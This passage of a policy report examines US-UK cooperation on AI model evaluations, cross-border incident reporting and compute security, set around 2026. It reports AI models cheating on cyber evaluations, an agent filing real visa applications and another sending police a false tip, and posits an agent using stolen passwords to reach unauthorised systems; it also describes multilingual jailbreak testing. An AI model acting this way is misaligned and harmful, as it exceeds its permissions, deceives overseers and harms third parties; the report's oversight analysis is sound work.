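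The Asian deals are not safe, because Washington could stall either of them by doing nothing, and no clause would stop it. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that projects might have to go through the usual proposals and reviews in both countries and that results could take years. But a government that wanted to use these deals as leverage would have to announce a new condition, whereas Britain had agreed to one in advance.

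Governments also have to renew the binding agreements that underlie these deals. The US and Japan extended their science agreement by only 18 months in July 2024, and it was close to expiring when McKenzie wrote. By then the State Department had eliminated the office that negotiated and oversaw such agreements. Without that office, agreements are probably more likely to lapse and harder to restore quickly, because somebody has to track the expiry dates and prepare the paperwork. The US and China let their agreement lapse for more than three months in 2024.

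### Do laboratory links outlast political quarrels?

People who run joint projects often argue that laboratories keep working together when their governments are in dispute. The Technology Prosperity Deal offers some good evidence for this, because while it was suspended or only partly revived, the Princeton fusion laboratory and the UK Atomic Energy Authority signed a memorandum and planned to link their supercomputers. The two governments were due to sign a joint statement on regulating fusion on the same day as the computing agreement, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Closer regulation was one of the stalled deal's aims, so officials were carrying out part of the deal by another route.

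Quantum officials also kept meeting. British ministers hosted senior American counterparts in London in the spring of 2026 (Parallel Parliament). The two defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems in September, the same month the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI. The partnership will work partly on protecting critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

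The older cases are less encouraging. British and American scientists worked very closely at Los Alamos, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that exchange. CERN cancelled the memoranda for individual experiments along with the main agreement. British laboratories kept many of their partners during the Horizon dispute, but mainly because the UK Treasury replaced the lost grants.

Whether laboratory links survived a dispute seems to have depended on what it was about. They survived when governments were arguing about trade or customs checks and had no particular wish to stop the science, but not when a government objected to the partner itself or wanted to keep the knowledge at home. Four cases can't prove this, but the pattern is a bad sign for AI testing. A White House that wants to see American models before foreigners do is restricting the knowledge itself, as Congress did in 1946,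 and friendly relations between AISI and CAISI are unlikely to change its mind.

Cooperation stopped more slowly when an agreement was already in force. Russia was at war with a country that most of CERN's members supported, but its scientists still had 33 months to finish their work because their fixed-term agreement was in force. Britain's two recent disputes were with allies, but it immediately lost access to Horizon and the Technology Prosperity Deal because neither had fully taken effect. Even 30 days' warning would let a testing institute finish an evaluation and return or delete what it had borrowed.

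Having something the other side needed also helped restore cooperation, at least over the long run. British uranium and then British bombs gave the US a reason to resume it. Britain's position in AI is weaker. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Britain wanted to "own" its capability in quantum technology and fusion but could not do so completely in AI and would have to collaborate. He also said that science relations with the US were "not straightforward at the moment" because they were tied up with a trade deal. In return for cooperation, AISI can offer mostly its tests and the people who write them. These are of some value to CAISI, which has a much smaller budget, but the US could do without them more easily than it could have done without uranium in 1947.

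If AISI and CAISI write an implementing arrangement, they should make it take effect on signature, as the Japanese deal does, and not link it to trade. They could let either side withhold a particular test or result for security reasons, as the 1958 agreement does, but require that side to name what it is withholding and continue the rest of the work. They should also copy the 1958 agreement's rule that shared material stays protected after cooperation ends.

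## Sharing evaluations of AI models

AISI and its American counterpart have published joint tests of at least three AI models since 2024. They worked under non-binding memoranda, which were enough for comparing methods and scores. But when the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, the memoranda gave Britain no right to object.

### A pre-release test, step by step

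AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it maintains relationships with the main American companies. Its blog records a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026, and continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. These relationships make it likely that AISI will hear about a coming launch, but a developer can still exclude AISI from any particular launch.

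The developer then arranges access to the model, for example through a remote connection. The public version is of limited use because its safeguards may block hacking tasks, so testers would measure refusals instead of ability. When AISI and CAISI compared American models with a Chinese one in July 2026, they tested the closed American models with some safeguards turned off, according to CAISI (2026). Outsiders normally need the developer's help to turn off these safeguards.

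Testers also need a version close to the one customers will get. In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The model finished a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later a newer version finished it in six of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Results from the earlier version would have been out of date within weeks.

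The corporate attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. In the July test, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, so two institutes could get different scores from the same model by setting different limits. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read what a model did as well as count the tasks it completed.

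To compare results from a joint test, the institutes need each other's settings, scoring rules and scores, and ideally the full records of what the model did. Some of this information may be confidential, so the institutes may need the developer's permission to exchange it. The developer should get the findings too, preferably early enough to fix weaknesses before the launch. The developer doesn't have to wait for the report before launching, or act on it.

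Finally, the institutes decide what to publish. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods. It would still withhold sensitive test questions about weapons and hacking, and details of how to get around a model's safeguards. This seems about right, because readers can judge the result without getting instructions for an attack.

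### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed the first memorandum on AI testing in April 2024, and it took effect immediately. The two institutes planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to explore staff exchanges. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

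On its blog, the British AISI described the memorandum as an agreement to jointly test advanced models and "share model access". The American announcement was less ambitious and does not mention sharing access to models.

| Plan in April 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A joint test of a publicly accessible model | A test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Sharing findings and research | Joint published results, and common guidance through an international network |
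| Staff exchanges | The two governments listed them as an aim again in September 2025 |
| Sharing access to models (British summary only) | Joint tests of two American models before release in 2024; a White House request to withhold new models from AISI in 2026 |

At first the institutes did more than the American announcement had promised. They published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, and of OpenAI's o1 on December 18, having tested both models before their release. Both evaluations came out within nine months of the signing of the memorandum, about a third of the time it took to agree on the Fermilab neutrino project. Goodwill probably contributed more to this speed than the memorandum did, since both governments and both developers wanted the tests.

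In September 2025, as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, the governments restated their plans for measurement work and staff exchanges. But the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* contains no plan for joint tests or shared access to models. It therefore offered Britain less access than AISI had thought it was getting from the first memorandum.

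The Kimi K3 test shows how well the two institutes can still work together. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on July 23, which gave defenders a few days' warning.

One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known weaknesses in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best at hacking among models with downloadable weights. The most serious result is running an attacker's own code on the target, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the leading models achieved on about 20 tasks. In a simulated corporate attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and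 its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

CAISI describes the limits of these results. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The finding that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models is more reliable because both tests support it.

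Kimi K3 was also a politically easy choice. Moonshot had already released it, so the institutes presumably didn't need special permission, and neither government had reason to protect a Chinese company's product. For the American half of the comparison, the institutes still depended on the developers to provide models without their usual safeguards.

### Testing with ten members

AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network that dates from November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network has published three joint testing exercises. The second tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English.

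Singapore's institute led this exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institute chose two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The participating institutes then helped translate them, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

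Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, to check whether a slightly different computing setup changed the results. A third AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked its grades. If a person and the model disagreed, the person's grade counted.

Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, although every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against trick prompts. The gaps between English and other languages should worry developers who test mainly in English, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the exercise used only two models and mostly one run per language.

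The disagreements over grades were probably more useful to testers. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Graders might disagree about whether to pass such an answer for its warning or fail it for the instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to refuse indirectly, and a grader looking for an explicit "no" could easily miss the refusal.

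The human graders were not fully consistent either, and occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes also had to add a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted none of the others. Vij and colleagues concluded that an AI grader shows promise for a first pass but that people still need to check the subtle cases.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others graded them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that human graders could see the AI grades while making their own. This may have nudged them towards agreeing with the AI graders, so their agreement is weaker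 evidence that the AI grades were right.

Nine of the ten members took part in both the language exercise and the agent exercise. The United States was missing from both.

Members also took part in different ways. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. In the agent exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

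Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or models they relied on were at most partly independent. AISI is far richer than these projects and writes excellent tests, but it has a similar weakness because a developer can withdraw the model AISI wants to test.

### What the testers agree on

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI said the American side wanted technical practices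 that would promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The Trump administration probably preferred a network about measurement to one about safety.

The members published their first points of consensus in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, report their methods clearly enough for others to repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also check the quality of their results, perhaps by reading records of what the model did, and consider different languages and cultures.

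Few scientists would object to any of the eight points, and none of the points commits a member to give another its tests, its results or access to a model. The harder matters are on the accompanying list of open questions, which includes what evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

The network's first full guidance followed in July 2026 and is more specific. According to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), evaluators who compare models should always score the answers the same way, but they don't always have to use the same prompts. If AISI wants to measure two models' full abilities, for instance, it may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that works well on one may work poorly on the other. The guidance also recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample, which fits what the language exercise found.

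The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Governments worried about hacking and weapons care most about the omitted tests, and the Kimi K3 test was largely of this kind. The members plan to work on agents next.

Comparable results would be useful well beyond the network. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report on an assessment of 24 countries that they led for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. They found that most countries were better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation, and they called for coordinated tests that produce comparable evidence.

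### The dispute of autumn 2026

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited group of American organisations. It had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, but did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out.

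OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and AISI had tested it beforehand. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", so the danger of a model's abilities alone can't explain why Mythos 5.1 was kept from Britain.

A UK Cabinet Office spokesperson emphasised AISI's continuing work with Anthropic and told reporters that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". The Next Web reported that officials privately feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

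The Next Web noted that withholding one model might be a one-off decision and suggested watching the next launch. The next launches came on September 22, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan wrote that a British official confirmed the report the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

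The White House wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and the US government would want to repair its own systems before more people could use the model. AISI had also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. That might lead a cautious official to want fewer places testing such models, although it was not the reason the White House reportedly gave.

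The argument justifies a short American head start better than it justifies excluding AISI until after launch. Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models were already on the market by the time of the Politico report, so AISI could presumably use the public versions, but it could no longer report weaknesses before customers got the models. Private American organisations were also using Mythos 5.1 while an allied government's testers were not.

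A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model". The early access that Britain's AISI had to Astra fits that policy only if American agencies had already finished testing the model. If so, the US can review models first without shutting Britain out, as long as its tests are quick enough.

Commentators disagreed about what Britain should learn from the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such cases because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the episode a loss for safety in general because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

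The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. If Britain made testing a condition of sale, a developer could comply by not selling there. The rule would therefore help with models that companies want to sell in Britain, but probably not with one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to Americans.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. The lobbying worked faster than most formal procedures would have. The restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

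The reversal lets developers share their models with AISI but doesn't require them to. The Straits Times reported that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on it, so its exact terms are unclear. AISI's blog had listed no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 by October 26. AISI may have tested the model without publishing the results, or it may still have been waiting for access.

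The two governments also still disagree about regulation. The day after the report, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so another dispute over a new model seems quite possible.

### Sharing the test without the product

The planned US-UK taskforce on quantum benchmarking is a useful comparison, because it would also share ways of measuring a product without sharing the product. Quantum computers vary widely in design, and a machine with more basic components is not necessarily better at solving problems. A benchmark is a standard task that any machine can attempt, so buyers and governments can compare the results. According to the White House text, the taskforce would cover hardware, software and algorithms. A manufacturer could run the agreed tasks on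 its own machine and report the scores without sending the machine abroad.

Agreement should be easier to reach in quantum computing than in AI safety. A manufacturer with a good machine wants everyone to see its score, while an AI developer gains little from an official finding that its model is good at hacking. Quantum benchmarking can also usually wait until the machine is on sale, but a safety test loses much of its value after the model's release.

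Publishing the tasks would spoil a test of an AI model but not one of a quantum computer, although a manufacturer may tune its machine to do well on a known benchmark. A quantum taskforce could therefore mostly do without the secrecy rules that AISI and CAISI need.

Agreements between governments can cover most of what the taskforce needs. AISI and CAISI can likewise promise each other test methods, common scoring rules and staff exchanges, because they control these themselves, but they cannot promise access to a company's unreleased model, which the company controls.

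The US government could still promise to limit its own interference. For example, it could agree that American agencies would have up to 14 days to test a new model before AISI, and that it would then not ask the developer to withhold the model from Britain. The developer could still refuse to share the model, but in September 2026 the government's request was a large part of the problem. The White House would surely want an exception for serious security risks. If it used the exception, it should have to tell Britain so and say for how long.

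Shared methods could also reduce the harm when AISI has no access to a new model. If the two institutes used the same tests and scoring rules, CAISI could run AISI's tests on the model and send back the results, as long as the developer agreed. The network's language exercise worked similarly. Singapore ran the models, and most of the other institutes only read and graded the answers.

Having CAISI run AISI's tests would be a poor substitute for AISI testing the model directly. AISI would have to hand over its private tests and trust CAISI to run them properly, and AISI's staff could not follow up when the model did something unexpected. CAISI would need enough people and computing power for the extra work, which is doubtful on its small budget. But AISI would at least learn before the launch how the model did on AISI's tests.

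## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Tests before release miss some faults, and some models cause trouble while developers are still testing them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

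These incidents affected American institutions, and Anthropic itself told American officials about them. If the model had sent its tip to the police in Manchester, the 2017 US-UK science agreement would not have required the US government to tell the British government anything.

### What counts as an incident

In October 2026 three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaches its operator's limits, even if this affects nobody outside the company. In a cybersecurity incident, by contrast, the target is a computer system or its information. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

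These distinctions help engineers find the cause, but an ally mostly needs to know whether the same thing could happen at home. For sharing between governments, a useful definition of an AI incident is an event or test result showing that a model has caused, or could soon cause, serious harm in the partner's country. The definition should apply whether a hacker or the model itself initiated the incident.

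Reports of incidents can take three routes. A company reports to its own government, which needs enough detail to investigate. That government may warn an allied government, which mainly needs to know which version of the model is affected, what sets off the fault and how to contain it. A government may also inform the public, usually later and without the company's secrets. Companies hold most of the facts, so allied governments will have little to share if neither gets its companies to report.

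### The duties that produce reports

The EU, California and the White House all tell AI developers to report incidents, but their rules differ a great deal.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Confidentiality | May officials send it to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Officials must protect trade secrets | Yes, to a regulator covered by a confidentiality arrangement |
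| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from the state's public records law | Not on the list of recipients |
| White House task force statement | "Incidents involving their models", not defined | "Immediately" | None specified | Not mentioned |

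The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means those that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. California's threshold is ten times higher. Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Those that signed the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

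The EU law is the only one of the three that expressly deals with foreign governments. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. A bilateral agreement could therefore allow exchanges that the law would otherwise bar. A science agreement might not be enough, though, because AISI is a testing institute, not a regulator. A short arrangement written specifically for exchanging confidential information would be safer.

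The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after seriously considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A report about a danger to British hospitals could therefore reach the federal government, but it would reach the British government only if federal officials forwarded it or the developer sent a copy itself, which the law doesn't prohibit.

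California also sets a high threshold for what developers must report. The visa applications would probably not have qualified, since they injured nobody and the model apparently wasn't deceiving Anthropic. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but not to keep particular records or investigate in a particular way. If an ally receives a report and asks for a step-by-step record of what the model did, the developer may not have kept one.

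The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued its statement on October 9, 2026, the day Anthropic told it about the incidents. Its leaders called notification and repair "not optional". They wanted Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved and the public" and to help "any harmed Americans". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it specified no penalties. A British victim might count as an entity involved, but the statement contains nothing about telling the British government.

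Six days later the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress by early December. None had become law, so the American demand with the shortest deadline has the weakest legal basis.

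Allies also need to know which US office to contact. AISI's usual partner is CAISI, but a Pentagon official is designing the reporting system. The October guidance adds channels to NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. California's law could eventually simplify this, because it lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule, even one that doesn't require a report to California. Companies could then send a single report to one federal office, and allies could direct their questions there.

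### Britain, Canada and the Five Eyes

On October 13, 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans for compatible security standards, regular exchanges on what new models can do and, possibly, coordinated tests. The two governments also plan to share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

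The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have shared intelligence for decades. They have secure networks, cleared staff and long experience of protecting each other's secrets, so Britain and Canada don't have to build a new channel for reporting AI incidents. The partnership has already dealt with AI through its members' cybersecurity bodies, which in June 2026 called on organisations to act on the fast-changing risk of AI-assisted attacks.

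The announcement specifies almost nothing that an incident channel would need. It doesn't mention incidents, and "sensitive reporting" could mean intelligence about a hostile state's use of AI rather than a company's account of its own model's failure. It sets no trigger, deadline, named contact or rules for protecting company secrets. It is also unclear whether the other three members would see what Britain and Canada exchange. This matters because a Canadian official with bad news about an American model might want American officials to know at once, or might prefer to check the finding with British officials first.

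An intelligence channel suits a warning that spies are trying to steal a model, but the people at risk may not be cleared to read classified reports. For a fault in a product that thousands of organisations use, Britain and Canada would need an unclassified version ready to send the same day. Japan, France and South Korea belong to the international testing network but not to the Five Eyes, so they would need another channel.

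### How nuclear regulators warn each other

Nuclear safety regulators have exchanged incident reports across borders for decades, mostly without using intelligence channels. British and American regulators have worked together since 1975, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S., U.K. Nuclear Regulators Renew, Expand Cooperation* (2025). The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *International Memorandum of Understanding / Information Exchange Arrangements* lists about 30 such documents, including one from 2019 with China and a three-way one from 2024 with the American and Canadian regulators.

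The British and American regulators renewed their memorandum in September 2025. ONR's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers only unclassified information. The regulators may send each other reports on accidents and shutdowns, records of how often components fail, and "early notification of important incidents". They have not defined "early" or "important". Each regulator names an administrator, who normally receives everything the other side sends.

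The memorandum's rules for operators' secrets are much more practical than those in the US-UK science agreement. The sender marks every page. The receiving regulator can show the document to its own staff and to other government departments, but only after recording why each needs it. Nobody may use it commercially. Contractors can see it only if the sender agrees in writing and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. If the sender forgets to mark a document, it should tell the receiver as soon as possible, and the receiver should try to recover the unmarked copies. The protection is meant to continue after the memorandum ends.

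This memorandum isn't legally binding, and either regulator can leave with 30 days' notice. A regulator can also refuse a request if it decides, "in its absolute discretion", that answering would be commercially damaging or harm national security. It could use this discretion to withhold information about an embarrassing incident.

The State Department's *Arrangement Between the United States of America and France* (2018) says that American and French regulators "shall exchange" listed types of information, including early advice of serious operating incidents. It also requires them to send each other research results immediately if public safety requires early attention, whereas the British memorandum promises only "best efforts" on such results. The firmer French wording would suit AISI and CAISI better, because much of what they would need to report is a research result, namely a test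 that went badly.

Nuclear regulators can manage with a loose memorandum because they also have stricter rules to rely on. They license reactors, and operators must report to them. An American plant must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. An international convention adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, also requires governments to promptly notify other countries of accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. AISI and CAISI have no licensing power and no such convention, so they would get much less from copying the memorandum alone. The texts also show only what regulators plan to send, not how quickly warnings have arrived.

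The arrangement with China suggests that countries can exchange safety information without being allies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends incident reporting as a safer subject for talks with China than technical safety research. A test of whether a model can hack, for example, could help a rival train a model to hack, whereas lessons about running a reporting system reveal little about how to build a better model. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. The United States has already agreed on an AI incident channel with China, so it should be able to agree on one with the United Kingdom.

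### A fault found in one country and in use in the other

Suppose AISI and CAISI have signed an implementing arrangement modelled on the one between the energy departments. CAISI tests a new version of an American company's AI agent. When the agent can't open a file it needs, it searches for other people's passwords and uses them to enter systems it has no permission to use. The test network contains the damage. But a group of British hospitals already uses an older version of the agent to schedule operations, and that version probably has the same fault.

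The domestic rules don't help much here. Nobody has died or been injured, so the company probably has nothing to report under California's law, and the EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. The White House wants companies to disclose incidents immediately, but in this case the US government already knows and still needs to warn the British government.

The science agreement makes that warning easier to send. The arrangement gives CAISI's testers a known contact at AISI, and the treaty protects any trade secrets that CAISI marks. AISI's staff know CAISI's methods from joint tests, so they could probably reproduce the fault on the hospitals' version within a day or two.

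But the agreement doesn't oblige CAISI to warn AISI at all, let alone by a deadline. A government lawyer could spend two weeks checking whether CAISI's contract with the developer allows a warning, without the US breaking any promise to Britain. Even after CAISI warned AISI, the confidentiality rules could cause delays in London, because AISI might need the company's permission before giving the hospitals any details that counted as trade secrets.

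The institutes could fix much of this in their arrangement. If either found a fault that could soon cause serious harm in the other country, it would call a named duty officer within 24 hours, the limit California sets for imminent danger. The first warning would cover only the affected versions, what sets off the fault and how to contain it. It would include no trade secrets, so AISI could forward it to the hospitals immediately. The full technical report would follow within a few days, with each page marked as the nuclear regulators mark theirs. If developers agreed, their contracts with each institute would also give advance permission for such warnings.

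The deadline would cover only what the institutes found themselves. If the company had discovered the fault in its own laboratory, Britain would depend on the company telling the US government or AISI.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make discovery happen sooner. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to Philadelphia in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 24-hour reporting rule would have shortened that delay of more than two months by only days. Most of the delay came before the company noticed what its model had done, and an agreement between governments can't supply the monitoring needed to notice sooner.

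### Would companies report less?

Companies might reasonably object to having their incident reports shared abroad. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information is valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to people trying to prevent the next failure. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A company whose report might reach London, Ottawa and Brussels has to consider regulators and courts there too, so it may write less or decide that a close call wasn't an incident.

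Fines give companies only a limited incentive to report incidents. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for failing to report. A fine of that size would hardly affect the biggest companies. Officials also can't punish a company for hiding a near-miss if they never hear about it.

The White House seems to have accepted part of the objection. In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But that advice covers only American agencies, so a British regulator that received the same report could still act on it. The nuclear memorandum wouldn't prevent this, since it bars commercial use of an operator's secrets but allows government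 use.

An AI arrangement should therefore go further than the nuclear one. The receiving government could promise not to use a shared report as evidence against the company that wrote it, unless it obtained the same facts another way. British regulators would lose useful evidence, but without the promise they might never have received the report. An arrangement between two institutes could not bind every regulator or stop a court from ordering disclosure in a private lawsuit. These limits are another reason to keep the first warning short and leave out who knew what and when.

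Sharing reports with allies may also reduce companies' candour less than they suggest, at least for serious incidents. Anthropic published an account on the day of the White House statement, and AI companies had been publishing more such accounts in the preceding weeks, as Curi and colleagues reported. Once a company has described an incident publicly, it has less to fear from an ally reading about it. These accounts still don't replace a direct warning. Anthropic's gave no details about the other government agencies involved, and companies decide when to publish.

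The objection is more convincing for near-misses, because they cause no harm that would reveal them and companies report them mostly by choice. Allies can usually learn from near-misses without knowing the company's name, so they could exchange anonymous summaries of which safeguards failed and how often, much like the annual summary of incidents that California must produce from January 2027. But when a model already in use abroad has a serious fault, warning its users is worth some loss of candour. The hospitals in the example won't know to switch off the agent's access to their passwords until somebody tells them about the fault.

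## Protecting chips, data centres and model weights

An implementing arrangement could help AISI and CAISI share tests and warnings, but neither institute controls the chips that AI models run on or the buildings that house them. Compute security involves four jobs, and science ministries have little power over any of them. In the table, "cluster" means a large group of chips connected to work as one computer.

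| Job | What can go wrong | Who controls it | What a science ministry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the diversion of chips | A dealer in an approved country resells servers to a Chinese laboratory | Export licensing and customs officials | Nothing about licences |
| Guarding the data centre | An intruder or a bribed technician reaches the servers | The owner, with help from police and security agencies | Set conditions for computers it pays for |
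| Preventing theft of model weights | A hacker or an employee copies the file | The developer and the company hosting the model, with advice from cybersecurity agencies | Fund research, but not give a company orders |
| Checking what a cluster is doing | A customer secretly trains a dangerous model | The operator and, in some cases, export officials | Fund research and lend its own machines for trials |

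Chips, data centres and model weights each need their own protection. Guards at a data centre can't stop a hacker from copying weights over the internet, and a secure data centre can still rent its chips to a customer who shouldn't have access to them.

### American rules on chips for allies

On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced new export rules for AI chips, which took effect four days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rules and directed the department to issue them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). No science agency appears to have been involved.

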